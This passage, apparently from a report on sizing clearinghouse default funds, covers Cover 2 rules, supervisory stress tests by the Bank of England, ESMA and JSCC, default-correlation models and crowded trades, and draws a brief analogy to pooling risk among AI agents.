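Clearinghouses can avoid passing on this cost by asking Member 1 for more margin. Under the Australian standard, a clearinghouse must run stress tests every day and obtain more resources if the projected losses exceed what it holds. The standard suggests calling for extra margin from the members responsible if only one or a few cause the shortfall, and enlarging the fund if the losses are consistently spread across many members.

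In this example, Member 1 would post the whole $220 million as margin. Its stressed loss over initial margin would fall back to $580 million, the Cover 2 requirement would return to $1,110 million, and the other members would pay nothing more. But the $220 million would protect the clearinghouse only against Member 1's failure.

The Australian standard requires the clearinghouse to explain in advance when it will call for extra margin, what collateral it will accept, and how quickly the member has to pay, but it doesn't set a percentage of the fund at which the clearinghouse must make this call. The clearinghouse should also check from time to time that members understand what it might ask of them, because they have to be able to raise the money.

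A member can also face extra charges because it looks more likely to fail, even if its positions have not grown. The Reserve Bank of Australia expects clearinghouses to be able to call for more collateral from a member, or restrict its trading, when they doubt its finances. These powers matter because the usual calculations measure what a failure would cost but not how likely it is. Two members with identical portfolios normally post the same initial margin even if one is close to bankruptcy.

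### How much the shared fund saves

Heilbron and Schwartz derive a formula for how much a clearinghouse has to collect in advance. They assume that all members hold positions of equal size. In simplified notation, the total is

N × L ÷ (1 + (N/n − 1) × g),

where N is the number of members, L is the loss each would leave in the stress scenario before the clearinghouse uses any collateral, n is the number of failures it plans for, and g is the default fund's share of the total. The rest of the total is initial margin. The formula follows from requiring that the margin of the n failed members and the whole default fund together cover n losses.

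The table shows the total for 30 members that would each leave a loss of $100 million.

| Default fund as a share of the total | Cover 1 | Cover 2 | Cover-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,000 million | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
| 14% | $593 million | $1,014 million | $3,000 million |
| 30% | $309 million | $577 million | $3,000 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $200 million | $3,000 million |

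Under Cover 2, putting 14% of the money in a shared fund cuts the total needed by about two-thirds. Sharing saves nothing if the clearinghouse has to plan for all 30 members failing together.

Real clearinghouses save less than the table suggests. The 99% standard for initial margin limits how far a clearinghouse can reduce margin and rely on the fund instead. Positions are also concentrated. At the median clearinghouse in Heilbron and Schwartz's data, the five largest members' share of initial margin ranged from about 50% to 63%. If the two largest members defaulted, their losses would therefore be much more than twice the average member's, and a large part of the fund would be their own money.

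### The size of actual funds

Heilbron and Schwartz averaged the quarterly figures that each of 51 large clearinghouses published from the third quarter of 2015 to the end of 2024. Prefunded resources here are initial margin, the default fund and the clearinghouse's own capital.

| | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefunded resources | $5.2 billion | $21.5 billion | $197.4 billion |
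| Default fund as a share of prefunded resources | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| Clearinghouse's own capital as a share of prefunded resources | 1.7% | 7.6% | 62% |

A clearinghouse at the median on all three measures would have a default fund of about $730 million and about $90 million of its own capital. Most of the rest of its money would be initial margin. The largest total, $197.4 billion, and the largest default fund share, 86%, come from different clearinghouses.

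Clearinghouses in these data usually sized their prefunded resources to Cover 2, which was the standard at the median and at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few planned for only one failure, and at least one planned for as many as five at some point.

The figures can't show whether any fund is large enough, because clearinghouses report them in different ways and Heilbron and Schwartz combined the separate services that many clearinghouses run. ESMA's text of Article 42 allows a clearinghouse to have a separate default fund for each class of product, and the median clearinghouse in the sample reported two services. A large total may therefore include a small fund for a risky market, like the commodity fund that Aas's default depleted.

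The calculation also measures losses, but a clearinghouse may need more cash than it eventually loses, because it has to make a failed member's payments within hours, before it has sold the member's contracts. According to Heilbron and Schwartz, clearinghouses report their cash stress tests on a Cover 1 basis, even where Cover 2 sets their prefunded resources.

The London Metal Exchange came close to this problem on 8 March 2022, after the price of nickel nearly quadrupled in three trading days. The exchange estimated that ordinary margin calls would have totalled about $20 billion and put between five and 12 members into default. Heilbron and Schwartz estimate that its clearinghouse had about $12.5 billion in cash and other resources it could use quickly, which would have covered the shortfall only if members paid more than 37.5% of the calls. The exchange cancelled that day's nickel trades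 instead.

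## What do the stress tests assume, and what have they found?

The size of a default fund depends on which price moves the clearinghouse tests. In the four-member example, the Cover 2 requirement of $1,110 million came from scenario 3. If the clearinghouse had tested only the other two scenarios, it would have collected $640 million from the same members for the same trades.

### Building a scenario

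A clearinghouse that applies past price moves to its members' current positions has to decide whether to copy those moves in percentage terms or in dollars. The Bank of England's *2024 CCP Supervisory Stress Test* (2024) included a 42% rise in the price of Brent crude oil for delivery in one month, compared with a previous record of 38%. Oil started from a higher price in the test, so the rise in dollars, which is what determines members' losses, was about twice the previous record.

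Scenarios can also be hypothetical, with price moves chosen to fit a story about what might go wrong. In the Bank's 2024 scenario, escalating geopolitical and trade tensions pushed up the prices of oil, gas and metals. To keep the moves realistic, the Bank looked for past episodes that resembled the story and scaled them until the expected effect on profits and losses at each clearing service matched the worst in that service's history.

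For its next test, the Bank of England fitted a statistical distribution to past price moves and drew scenarios from it (*2025 CCP Stress Test*, 2025). It started with more than 800 prices and interest rates. Many of them usually move together, so it reduced them to 100 underlying patterns, called principal components, that account for over 90% of the variation. In one pattern all metals might rise together, while in another some might rise and others fall. The Bank then linked the patterns with a copula, a function that describes how likely several things are to be extreme at the same time, because prices that have little to do with each other on normal days may fall together in a crisis. Each draw from the distribution gives a complete set of price moves.

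The Bank chose a scenario consistent with fragmenting world trade and worries about government debt. In it, the FTSE 100 share index fell 16% in two days, Brent crude 17% and copper 10%, while the yield on ten-year UK government bonds rose by 0.79 percentage points in five days. The Bank specified about 900 such moves, and each clearinghouse worked out what they implied for everything else it clears.

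The Bank rated this a 1 in 3,500 event compared with the historical distribution of moves over a few days, so the figure doesn't mean once in 3,500 years. If each trading day counts as one draw, 3,500 draws take about 14 years.

### Daily tests, supervisors' tests and reverse tests

Clearinghouses also run their own tests frequently. Japan Securities Clearing Corporation tests whether its margin and default funds are sufficient at least once a day, according to its *Loss Compensation* (2024). These tests determine how much members pay.

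LCH's currency service, ForexClear, reported that its peak stress loss in the last quarter of 2025 was $1.1 billion if one member defaulted and $1.8 billion if two did, according to FX Markets' *ForexClear stress losses surge as member concentration rises*. Both were the highest since 2019. Over the same quarter, the five largest members' share of initial margin rose by nine percentage points.

Supervisors run stress tests less often than clearinghouses do, but they apply the same scenario to several clearinghouses on the same date, so they can compare the results and look at the system as a whole. The Bank of England's tests cover the three UK clearinghouses: ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear. The Bank uses the results to decide what to ask the clearinghouses about, and does not give them a pass or fail.

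In a reverse stress test, the tester makes the assumptions worse until the clearinghouse's money runs out, rather than choosing a scenario and calculating the loss.

### The Bank of England's 2025 test

The Bank used members' actual positions and collateral from 26 March 2025, which it chose because it came before the market turbulence over tariffs in April. It assumed that the two members whose default would cost each clearing service the most failed overnight and paid nothing more. It also assumed that none of their clients could move to another member, and that the failed members had already withdrawn any collateral above the required margin.

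The table shows how much of the surviving members' default fund contributions each service would have used. The last column adds the cost of selling large positions.

| Clearing service | Main products | Price moves only | With selling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe, futures and options | Energy, shares, bonds | 19% | 39% |
| LME Clear | Metals | 12% | 53% |
| LCH ForexClear | Currencies | none | 16% |
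| LCH RepoClear | Loans secured on UK government bonds | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| LCH EquityClear | Shares | none | none |

Price moves alone would also have used up a small part of the fund at SwapClear, LCH's interest-rate swap service. No service would have run out of prefunded money, even with selling costs included.

The assumption about clients makes a large difference at ICE Clear Europe. If all the failed members' clients had moved to other members, the clearinghouse's own capital would have covered the whole loss, so surviving members would have paid nothing. The Bank of England considers its assumption the conservative one, and has proposed rule changes that would make such transfers more likely to succeed.

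Members that survive also need cash to meet their own margin calls. The 2025 scenario would have required about £90 billion in variation margin payments to the three clearinghouses and £8.4 billion in extra initial margin. Banks would have paid most of the variation margin, and non-bank firms at least £17 billion of it. The largest calls were a very small fraction of the assets that the big banks could quickly turn into cash. To assess the clearinghouses' own cash in 2025, the Bank relied on a questionnaire and its regular supervisory data rather than a full test.

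### The cost of selling a large position

The Bank knows the positions, so it can calculate the effect of the price moves precisely, but it has to estimate the cost of selling those positions. Its method assumes that a clearinghouse can sell 25% of a product's average daily trading volume each day without moving the price.

Suppose two failed members together have sold 50 million barrels of oil in a market that trades 20 million barrels a day. The clearinghouse can buy back 5 million barrels a day, so it needs ten trading days. The Bank estimates how far the price could move against the position in that time. It then assumes that a firm taking over the position would demand enough compensation to have at least a 90% chance of a profit, and adds that compensation to the loss.

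This method raised fund use at LME Clear from 12% to 53%, but had no effect at RepoClear because the UK government bond market is so large. Energy and metals are smaller markets where a few members can build up large positions.

Measuring a market by its daily trading volume can also exaggerate selling costs. Most trading on the London Metal Exchange is in contracts for delivery in three months, so contracts for other dates have low daily volumes even when many are outstanding. In 2024, the Bank of England tried using the number of outstanding contracts instead, which reduced estimated selling costs at LME Clear and ICE Clear Europe by as much as 55%.

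Under the older method, the 2024 scenario used up LME Clear's whole default fund and 18% of the assessments it could call from surviving members, but the fund was enough when outstanding contracts were the measure. The Bank went back to the older method in 2025, so the 53% is on the cautious side of a wide range of estimates.

### Why the 2024 scenario caused larger losses

ICE Clear Europe would have used 61% of its fund in the 2024 test before any selling costs, compared with 19% in 2025. The price moves account for part of the difference. The 2024 scenario raised the price of copper by about 20%, more than the worst move on record, which was about 15%. The Bank cited the nickel price in March 2022 as its reason for exceeding the record. The two members whose defaults would have cost LME Clear the most had large short positions in copper, so they would lose money if the price rose.

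The clearinghouses also held less money than in the year before. Their margin models had raised collateral requirements in response to the volatile markets of 2022, and those requirements fell again as prices calmed.

To separate these causes, the Bank of England applied its 2023, 2024 and 2025 scenarios to each year's positions and resources. The 2024 scenario caused the largest losses in every case. The 2023 and 2025 scenarios were almost equally severe, but the clearinghouses had more collateral in 2023, so less of the loss reached the surviving members. These comparisons use a simplified model that assumes losses rise in proportion to price moves, so they are less exact than the main results.

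A fund can run out after a fairly small increase in a scenario's severity, because the failed members' own money covers only the first part of the loss. Suppose the failed members' positions lose $100 million and their collateral covers $70 million, so the fund has to pay $30 million. If the price moves are a fifth larger, the positions lose $120 million and the fund has to pay $50 million, or two-thirds more. In the 2024 test, ICE Clear Europe and LME Clear would have run out of prefunded money at about 1.2 times the scenario, even without selling costs.

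### Other groups of failing members

Cover 2 would be inadequate if many smaller failures together could cost more than the two largest. The Bank of England therefore tested the failure of four other groups in 2025 and included selling costs. The first three were all members that aren't banks, all members that aren't financial firms, and all members with more than a 0.2% chance of default within a year. The fourth was the pair of members whose failure at all three clearinghouses would cost the system most. For every service, the failure of its own Cover 2 pair cost at least as much as the failure of any of these groups.

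The result for the fourth group is true by definition, because a service's Cover 2 pair is the pair that costs it the most in a given scenario. The other three results do provide evidence, but they depend on the direction of the price moves.

In the 2025 scenario, falling oil and metal prices mostly hurt large international banks. Of the 18 non-bank members assumed to fail at each service, none at LME Clear and only three at ICE Clear Europe would have left a loss beyond their own collateral and fund contributions. In the 2024 scenario, where commodity prices rose, nine non-banks at LME Clear and eight at ICE Clear Europe would have left such losses. The failure of all non-banks in that scenario would have cost each service more than the failure of its two costliest members.

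The Bank of England called the 2024 result implausible because it required more than a third of the members, about 20 firms, to fail. That is a reasonable view when the firms are as different as pension funds and commodity brokers, but the argument would be weaker if the members had a common reason to fail.

When the 2025 price moves were reversed, the two members whose failures would be costliest at LME Clear were non-banks instead of large banks. The loss was larger, but it used a smaller share of the surviving members' money, because the failed members had contributed little and the big banks' contributions were still available. Under the same reversal, ICE Clear Europe would have used 30% of its fund, and the loss beyond failed members' resources at SwapClear more than doubled.

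### Looking for the breaking point

In the reverse test, the Bank increased the price moves to 1.5 and then 2 times those in the scenario, raised the number of failing members from one to five, and made their positions harder to sell. Larger price moves raised the total loss more than additional failures did. Each further failed member tends to be smaller than the last, and its positions may partly offset the others'.

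At the 2025 scenario's original severity, only three or more member failures plus selling costs used up ICE Clear Europe's fund. LME Clear could cover two failures at 1.5 times that severity without selling costs. At EquityClear, no combination of failures, severity and selling costs used any of the surviving members' money.

The Bank also tested a much wider range of price moves. It drew 50,000 scenarios from its fitted distribution and kept those that were both in the most extreme 1%, by a statistical measure of distance from normal market moves, and in the worst 5% by estimated losses. After it removed scenarios that closely resembled others, about 200 remained for each clearing service, or roughly 1,000 in all. Fewer than 10 of these exhausted the prefunded money at any clearinghouse when its two costliest members failed. In most of the others, the failed members' own resources covered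 all the losses.

This is better evidence than a single scenario, because a thousand different combinations of price moves are more likely to expose a weakness. But "fewer than 10 in 50,000" would be misleading as odds, because each scenario the Bank kept may represent several similar ones it removed, and the calculation used the simplified model.

### The European test

ESMA runs a similar exercise with scenarios from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. ESMA's latest published results are from its fifth test, in July 2024. ESMA (2024) assumed that the two groups with the largest total exposures failed together at every clearinghouse and, separately, that each clearinghouse lost the two groups whose failure would cost it the most.

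European clearinghouses and the most important foreign ones could withstand the credit and cash scenarios, but the results also showed gaps in concentration risk, according to Finadium's *ESMA*. Both supervisors therefore found the main weakness in the cost of dealing with large positions.

ESMA (2026) launched its sixth test in April 2026, covering 16 clearinghouses, two of them in the UK. It plans to publish the results in early 2027. For the first time, it will estimate the combined effect on members and others if clearinghouses use their recovery tools, such as assessments and reductions in gains. The Bank of England isn't running a public test in 2026 and plans its next for 2027.

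Clearinghouses also hold rehearsals, because a calculation can't show whether the same banks could supply traders and bids for several auctions at once. In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses rehearsed the failure of a member they had in common.

### A shortfall in Japan

JSCC tests its share-clearing division daily against Cover 2, and these tests found repeated shortfalls in 2025 and 2026. The table shows the days on which the estimated loss exceeded all the money the division held in advance (JSCC, 2026).

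| Quarter | Days with a shortfall | Largest shortfall | Default fund at end of quarter | Initial margin required at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2 | ¥6.3 billion | ¥25 billion | ¥97 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 1 | ¥6.0 billion | ¥26 billion | ¥78 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 2 | ¥4.4 billion | ¥28 billion | ¥77 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 6 | ¥9.8 billion | ¥33 billion | ¥284 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 7 | ¥26.0 billion | ¥38 billion | ¥168 billion |

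No member defaulted, so these losses were hypothetical. The largest shortfall, about $160 million, was more than two-thirds the size of the fund at the end of June 2026. The fund had grown by about half in a year, but the largest shortfall had quadrupled.

Walker (2026), in *JSCC's cash securities division chalks up biggest-ever stress breach*, gives a shortfall of ¥6.8 billion for the same quarter. The difference may come from the number of member failures assumed. An earlier article on the same site, *JSCC, ASX see hypothetical stress loss breaches in Q1*, measured the division's shortfall for the failure of a single member. If Walker did the same, the division's resources were at times too small even for Cover 1.

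Initial margin coverage rose over the same period, from 99.54% of outcomes in the 12 months to March 2026 to 99.80% in the 12 months to June. A clearinghouse can therefore exceed the 99% standard by more while its exposure to extreme losses grows.

JSCC collected additional collateral on the next business day each time, which is how daily tests are supposed to work. However, the division was short of money until the collateral arrived, and two members could have failed in the meantime.

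### Scenarios that come from price history

Supervisory tests are most reliable for checking whether a clearinghouse has enough money for a given set of price moves and member failures, because they use members' real positions and collateral. They can also reveal positions that are too large for their market, as the Bank's 2024 test did with copper at LME Clear.

Stress tests are less reliable as evidence that nothing worse will happen. The Bank of England was reassured that every scenario that exhausted a fund included price moves beyond the historical worst, but such moves do happen. The volatility of 2022 set a new historical worst for some of the services the Bank tests. The power-price gap that led to Einar Aas's default at Nasdaq also moved much further than it had in previous years. A clearinghouse can at least learn from such events, whereas someone sizing a fund for AI agents would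 have hardly any past losses to fit a distribution to.

Simplifying the history may also remove the price moves that matter to a particular member. The Bank's 100 patterns leave out up to 10% of the variation in prices. The gap between two closely related contracts usually changes very little, so the patterns could easily miss those changes. A trader like Aas could then hold a dangerous position that caused almost no loss in any of the 50,000 scenarios.

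These scenarios describe only prices. The supervisor decides separately which members fail, and the Bank's 1 in 3,500 figure doesn't include the chance that two large members default in the same week. Supervisors therefore test whether a clearinghouse could pay for two failures, but they don't estimate how likely a crisis is to cause three or more.

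## Is planning for two failures enough when members fail together?

Every clearinghouse that has to meet Cover 2 plans for two failures, whether it has 18 members or 170. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson call this unusual for a safety standard, because more members should mean more chances for something to go wrong.

The rule also leaves out every loss below the second largest. If 20 new members joined the four-member clearinghouse and each new member could leave a loss of $500 million, the requirement would stay at $1,110 million, but the losses from all members failing together would rise from $1,850 million to $11,850 million.

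Ignoring all but the two costliest members is safe only if, after one member fails, no more than one other can fail before the survivors refill the fund. Adding members makes three or more failures more likely, but it also makes the members that fail less likely to be the costliest ones. If two members fail at random, the chance that they are the costliest two is 1 in 45 with ten members and 1 in 435 with 30. Which effect matters more depends on how strongly the failures are linked and how much smaller the other members' losses are.

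### How one failure makes another more likely

Clearing members lend to each other, own similar assets and suffer in the same recessions, so the failure of one is a sign that others may be in trouble. Default correlation measures the strength of this link.

Murphy and Nahai-Williamson began with the price of insuring banks' debts through credit default swaps, which gives a rough estimate of how likely each bank is to fail. They gave every member the same average probability, then used a Gaussian copula to combine these probabilities into the chance that several members fail together.

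The simplest version has one shared factor. Each member gets a score for the period, and it fails if the score falls below a threshold. The score is

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e,

where Z is a random number that is the same for all members, such as the state of the economy, and e is a separate random number for each member, such as a fraud or a bad trade. Both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The correlation ρ sets how much of the score is shared. If ρ is zero, every member's fate is its own, and if ρ is one, all members with the same threshold fail together or survive together.

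Suppose each member has a 5% chance of failing, which puts the threshold at −1.645, and ρ is 30%, which Murphy and Nahai-Williamson take as a typical long-run average. When the shared factor is at its middle value, each member's chance of failing is about 2.5%. When the factor is as bad as it gets one time in 100, that chance rises to about 33%. If one member fails, the chance that a particular other member also fails rises from 5% to about 14%, not to 30%.

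The table works through this model for 30 members.

| | Unrelated failures | 30% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No member fails | 21% | 47% |
| One or two fail | 60% | 33% |
| More than two fail | 19% | 20% |
| Failures in the worst 1% of periods | 5 or more | 11 or more |
| Average number of failures beyond the second, when more than two fail | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Correlation has almost no effect here on how often more than two members fail. It doesn't change the average number of failures either, which is 5% of 30, or 1.5, in both columns. But it makes failures come in larger groups, with more quiet periods between them, so a clearinghouse could go for years without a default and still be badly exposed.

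Murphy and Nahai-Williamson say that the Gaussian copula underestimates the chance of many banks failing within a short time, so their results probably make Cover 2 look slightly safer than it is. They considered the copula acceptable for a handful of failures among about 50 members, but less reliable for larger numbers of failures.

They also applied the copula to the stress losses of a real service at a large UK clearinghouse, assuming that the worst scenario had happened and that members failed in order of cost, starting with the costliest. The most likely event that would exhaust a Cover 2 fund was the failure of three members, with a probability of 0.37% over three months. The loss remaining after the fund was exhausted would have been 27% of the fund. The calculation is cautious because three members chosen at random would usually cost much less than the three costliest.

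### Three ways to spread the same risk

The second part of the study replaces real members with 30 invented ones. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson gave each a 5% chance of failing, a rate they call unrealistically high but chose to make the differences easy to see. They kept the correlation at 30% and simulated many periods of market stress. Every case had the same total stressed loss over initial margin, and the cases differed only in how it was divided among the members.

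In the first case, a few members account for most of the loss, and each member's loss is smaller than the last by a roughly constant percentage. This exponential pattern fitted the actual losses at a large UK clearinghouse. In the second, one very large member, called a whale, accounts for 40% of the total, and the rest follow the same declining pattern. In the third, all 30 members would leave equal losses.

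| How the loss is divided | Cover 2 fund, as a share of the total | 99th-percentile loss, as a share of the total | Part of that loss the fund would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in a few members | 29% | 42% | 69% |
| One dominant member | 49% | 55% | 90% |
| Equal | 7% | 37% | 18% |

The 99th-percentile loss is the level that losses stay below in 99 out of 100 simulated periods. All of these periods are already stressed, so a loss above that level is rare even under stress. The percentages show how much Cover 2 depends on how losses are divided, but not how safe any real clearinghouse is.

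Cover 2 is weakest when members are equal, because the fund is then smallest. Suppose the members' losses total $3,000 million, an average of $100 million each, in all three cases. With equal members, Cover 2 requires $200 million, enough for two failures. With concentrated members it requires $870 million, enough for almost nine failures of average cost, and with a dominant member it requires $1,470 million. A large member makes the required fund larger, and that fund can pay for many smaller failures if the large member survives.

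Each member has a 5% chance of failing, so the average loss facing the fund is 5% of the total in every case. A Cover 2 fund is only 1.3 times this average when members are equal, 5.8 times when losses are concentrated, and 9.9 times when one member dominates.

Equal members exhaust the fund more often, but when losses exceed the fund, the average shortfall is similar in all three cases, at 11% of the total for concentrated or equal members and 9% when one member dominates.

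The 90% figure for a dominant member is also less reassuring than it looks, because the simulation takes each member's loss as given, and a clearinghouse would find a dominant member's positions much harder to sell. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson warn that the cost of selling them could cancel the benefit of the larger fund unless the clearinghouse charges extra margin for large positions. Nasdaq Clearing had no such charge when Einar Aas defaulted.

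### What happens as members join

If new members take over part of the existing business, the total risk stays the same. When losses are concentrated, the adequacy of Cover 2 falls as the membership grows from four to about 15, and then levels off. Newcomers are small compared with the largest two members, so they hardly affect the fund or the losses.

With equal members, it keeps getting worse. The table uses the same 5% default probability and 30% correlation.

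| Number of equal members | Cover 2 fund, as a share of the total | Failures at the 99th percentile | Part of that loss the fund would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 30 | 7% | 11 | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 34 | 6% |

As the membership grows, the 99th-percentile number of failures settles at about a third of the members, while the fund still covers two. If each new member brings new risk, the average shortfall beyond the fund grows roughly in proportion to the membership. A large group of AI agents with similar tasks and limits would be closer to the equal members in this table than to the members of a real clearinghouse, where a few members carry much of the risk.

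Raising the correlation makes this problem worse. If failures were unrelated, ten times as many equal members would mean about ten times as many failures on average, but the share of members that fail would be more predictable. With 30 members, the worst 1% of periods start at 5 failures, or 17% of members, and with many more members the figure would fall toward 5%. When a shared factor links the members, adding more can't bring that share below about a third.

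### A floor based on every member failing

Murphy and Nahai-Williamson suggest adding a second test to Cover 2. The default fund would also have to exceed a fixed percentage of the cover-all requirement, the amount needed if every member failed. They don't propose a percentage, but recommend that all systemically important clearinghouses first publish their Cover 2 and cover-all figures so that regulators can compare them.

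A floor of 25%, for example, would have no effect on the clearinghouses with concentrated losses or a dominant member, whose Cover 2 funds are already 29% and 49% of cover-all. It would raise the fund for 30 equal members from $200 million to $750 million, and each member's contribution from about $7 million to $25 million. That would pay for seven failures, still fewer than the 11 at the 99th percentile. Covering 11 would take a floor of about 37%, which would also force the clearinghouse with concentrated losses to collect more.

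The floor accounts for losses beyond the two largest, which Cover 2 leaves out. If 20 members with losses of $500 million each joined the four-member clearinghouse, a 25% floor would raise its fund from $1,110 million to about $2,960 million. But cover-all is the same whether or not members are likely to fail together, so regulators would have to build their view of default correlation into the percentage.

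### Losses that spread from one member to another

The copula links members through a shared factor, but it doesn't describe how one failure could cause another. In *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?*, Poce, Cimini and colleagues (2016) modelled this for the bond service of CC&G, the Italian clearinghouse. Some CC&G staff took part in the study. The service handles mostly Italian government bonds, and its members are mainly Italian banks.

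They first estimated each member's assets, debts and equity (assets minus debts) on a single day in 2016, using published accounts and share prices. They knew roughly how much each member had lent to and borrowed from other members in total, but not who had lent to whom, so they generated possible networks of loans that matched the totals. These networks used about 5% of the possible links, as in the Italian market for overnight loans between banks. Their results are averages over 1,000 runs.

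Losses spread through this network in two ways. When a bank's equity falls, its lenders lose money because their loans to it are worth less. The bank also lends less, so its borrowers have to replace the money, partly by selling assets at a discount. In the main version, a lender loses 60% of what it lent to a bank that fails, and borrowers have to replace 60% of lost funding by selling assets. A member defaults when its equity reaches zero, but it can pass on losses before then.

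Poce and colleagues compared two initial shocks of similar size. One hit every member and reduced equity by an average of 2.6%. The other was the Cover 2 event, in which the two members to which the clearinghouse had the largest exposure failed and no other member was hit at first. This was equivalent to a 3.0% loss of equity for each member.

After losses had spread for one round, most members were still fairly stable under the general shock, but the failure of two members (the Cover 2 event) had already caused many more defaults. If losses kept spreading with no intervention, the two cases ended with similar results. The defaulted members' exposures beyond their collateral came to €3.0 billion after the general shock and €3.2 billion after the Cover 2 event.

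CC&G's fund for bonds held €3.5 billion. The failure of the two costliest members alone would have used about half of it, and the other failures they caused would have raised the amount needed to €3.2 billion. The fund would have covered this, but CC&G generally sized it to four failures instead of two. A fund sized only to the two costliest members would have held roughly €1.75 billion, far less than needed. Poce and colleagues conclude that a Cover 2 fund might not be conservative enough.

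This depends on the harsh assumptions that no authority steps in and that members don't cut their lending or raise capital to protect themselves. If regulators stopped the process after the first round, the losses would be much smaller. The network of loans is also a statistical reconstruction, and misplacing a few large loans could change which banks fail. On the other hand, the model leaves out other ways for losses to spread, such as banks selling the same bonds at the same time, and includes only one of the clearinghouses these banks belong to.

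The result also depends on the size of the general shock, which Poce and colleagues set at 0.1% of the members' total assets. That was the top of a range they derived from Italian banks' losses on bad loans in 2014 and 2015. It would have taken a shock about ten times that size to exhaust CC&G's fund. The fund also ran out in the most extreme version of contagion, where lenders lose everything they lent to a failed bank and borrowers can replace lost funding only by selling assets. The defaulted members' exposures then exceeded the fund by up to 18%, although Poce and colleagues consider those settings unrealistic.

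ESMA had raised a similar concern after its first stress test of 17 European clearinghouses in 2015. It found the system resilient overall, as Poce and colleagues report, but noted that much of the protection came from the surviving members' money. Those members could lose enough to default themselves.

### Many members on the same side

Members can also become linked through their trades, even if they don't lend to each other. If many of them have made the same bet on a price, one large move against it causes them all losses, and a clearinghouse may have to deal with several failed members that hold the same position.

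Menkveld (2014), in *Crowded Trades*, illustrates this with four members and two trades of equal size. In the crowded case, Member 1 sells a security to Member 2, and Member 3 sells the same security to Member 4. In the uncrowded case, Members 3 and 4 trade a different security, whose price moves independently. Menkveld measures the clearinghouse's exposure by adding up members' losses without subtracting other members' gains, because the clearinghouse can't use one member's profit to pay for another's default.

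Crowding doesn't change the average exposure, but it makes the exposure vary more. Suppose each trade's daily gain or loss is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1 million. The average exposure is $1.6 million in both cases, but its standard deviation is $1.2 million when the trades are crowded and $0.85 million when they aren't. The chance that the members' combined losses exceed $4 million is about 4.6% with crowding and 0.9% without.

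Margin models usually miss this because they assess each member separately. Each of the four members has the same risk in both cases, so a clearinghouse using such a model would collect the same amount. Stress tests do better because they apply the same price move to everyone, but Cover 2 counts only the two largest losses, even if ten members have the same losing position.

Menkveld measured crowding at a clearinghouse for Danish, Finnish and Swedish shares from October 2009 to September 2010. His index compares the variability of actual exposure with what it would be if all members had traded a single security. The clearinghouse normally held about €200 million in margin, but it held more than €1 billion on the two days when crowding was highest. Menkveld calculates that margin would have had to be hundreds of millions of euros higher to account for the crowding.

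Menkveld proposes charging each member for what its portfolio adds to the clearinghouse's total risk. On one of the two days, a member that had posted more than €150 million would have owed less than €50 million under this method. Another that had posted about €100 million would have owed more than €150 million, because it had joined the crowded trade. *Crowded Positions* (Menkveld 2017), the published version of the study, finds that crowding adds about a third to the clearinghouse's exposure on turbulent days, when exposure is already high.

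Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2019), in *Central Counterparty Exposure in Stressed Markets*, later found the same pattern at shorter intervals, with more crowding when a clearinghouse's exposure is extreme or rising quickly. They point out that crowding can be harmless if members are hedging, since a member's gains elsewhere may offset its losses on cleared trades, but is more worrying if members are speculating.

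These studies measure what members could lose but don't estimate how many would fail. The 2014 model also assumes normally distributed price moves, which understates how often very large ones occur. Crowding still matters for default correlation because it leads to large margin calls on many members at once, as in Hong Kong in 1987.

### Covering a share of the members

If the danger grows with the membership, the number of failures that the fund is sized to cover could grow too. Capponi, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Designing Clearinghouse Default Funds*, derive such a rule from a model of how members behave. In the model, identical members each choose between a safe and a risky investment, and the clearinghouse can't observe their choices. The risky investment earns slightly more but makes default more likely. A regulator sets each member's contribution to the fund, and the clearinghouse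 pays any loss that the fund can't cover from its own capital.

A larger fund can lead members to choose a safe investment over a risky one, because each has more of its own money at stake. Capponi and colleagues give an example with eight members, in which each default costs $2 million. The safe investment earns $4.8 million on average with a 5% chance of default, while the risky one earns $5 million with a 20% chance. Money in the fund costs its owner 10%. Under Cover 2, each member contributes $0.5 million and all of them choose the risky investment. They would switch to the safe one if each contributed about $1.30 million, enough in total to pay for 5.18 defaults.

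That figure seems slightly too low. With these inputs, the paper's condition for members to choose the safe investment requires about $1.37 million each, or Cover 5.5. The difference doesn't affect the paper's main result, that a clearinghouse with many members should plan for a fixed fraction of them to fail. In this example the fraction is about two-thirds, so a clearinghouse with 30 members would plan for about 20 failures.

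Capponi and colleagues base their case for a larger fund on members' incentives, and their model assumes that defaults are independent, so the case doesn't rest on members failing together. The model also leaves out initial margin and treats all members as equal, and Murphy and Nahai-Williamson found Cover 2 weakest when members are equal. If tying up money in the fund is expensive enough, Capponi and colleagues find that Cover 2 is the better rule, because preventing defaults would cost more than the defaults.

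A later version of the model gives a very different fraction. Wang, Capponi and Zhang, in *A Theory of Collateral Requirements for Central Counterparties*, add initial margin and let the clearinghouse choose how much to collect in margin and in default fund contributions. As the number of members becomes very large, the best fund covers a share of them equal to the chance that a member defaults when it manages its risks properly. If contributions are too expensive, the best choice is no fund. With a 5% chance of default, the fund would cover two failures among 40 members and five among 100. Wang, Capponi and Zhang say their conclusions broadly hold when members differ in size.

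This smaller fraction depends on members failing independently. If a very large number of unrelated members each have a 5% chance of default, almost exactly 5% will fail, so a fund that covers 5% is enough. With a correlation of 30%, about a third would fail in the worst 1% of periods, and the fund would run out. Both versions imply that the number of failures covered should grow with the membership, but neither shows how large the fraction should be when failures are linked.

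*A Dynamic Model of Central Counterparty Risk*, a 2018 simulation study, also supports a fund that grows with the membership. As members join, the ratio of the default fund to initial margin stays fairly stable, while Cover 1 and Cover 2 funds fall increasingly short of the size recommended in the study. Because that size comes from the study's own model, the result can't settle the question alone.

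### The case for keeping two

Murphy and Nahai-Williamson themselves conclude that Cover 2 is prudent for the way losses are usually divided among members. They argue that markets tend to concentrate because a few large dealers see the most orders, can therefore offer better prices, and attract still more clients. The clearinghouse data that Heilbron and Schwartz collected also show concentration, with the five largest members typically providing half or more of the initial margin. The worst results in the studies above come mostly from models with equal members, which real clearinghouses rarely resemble.

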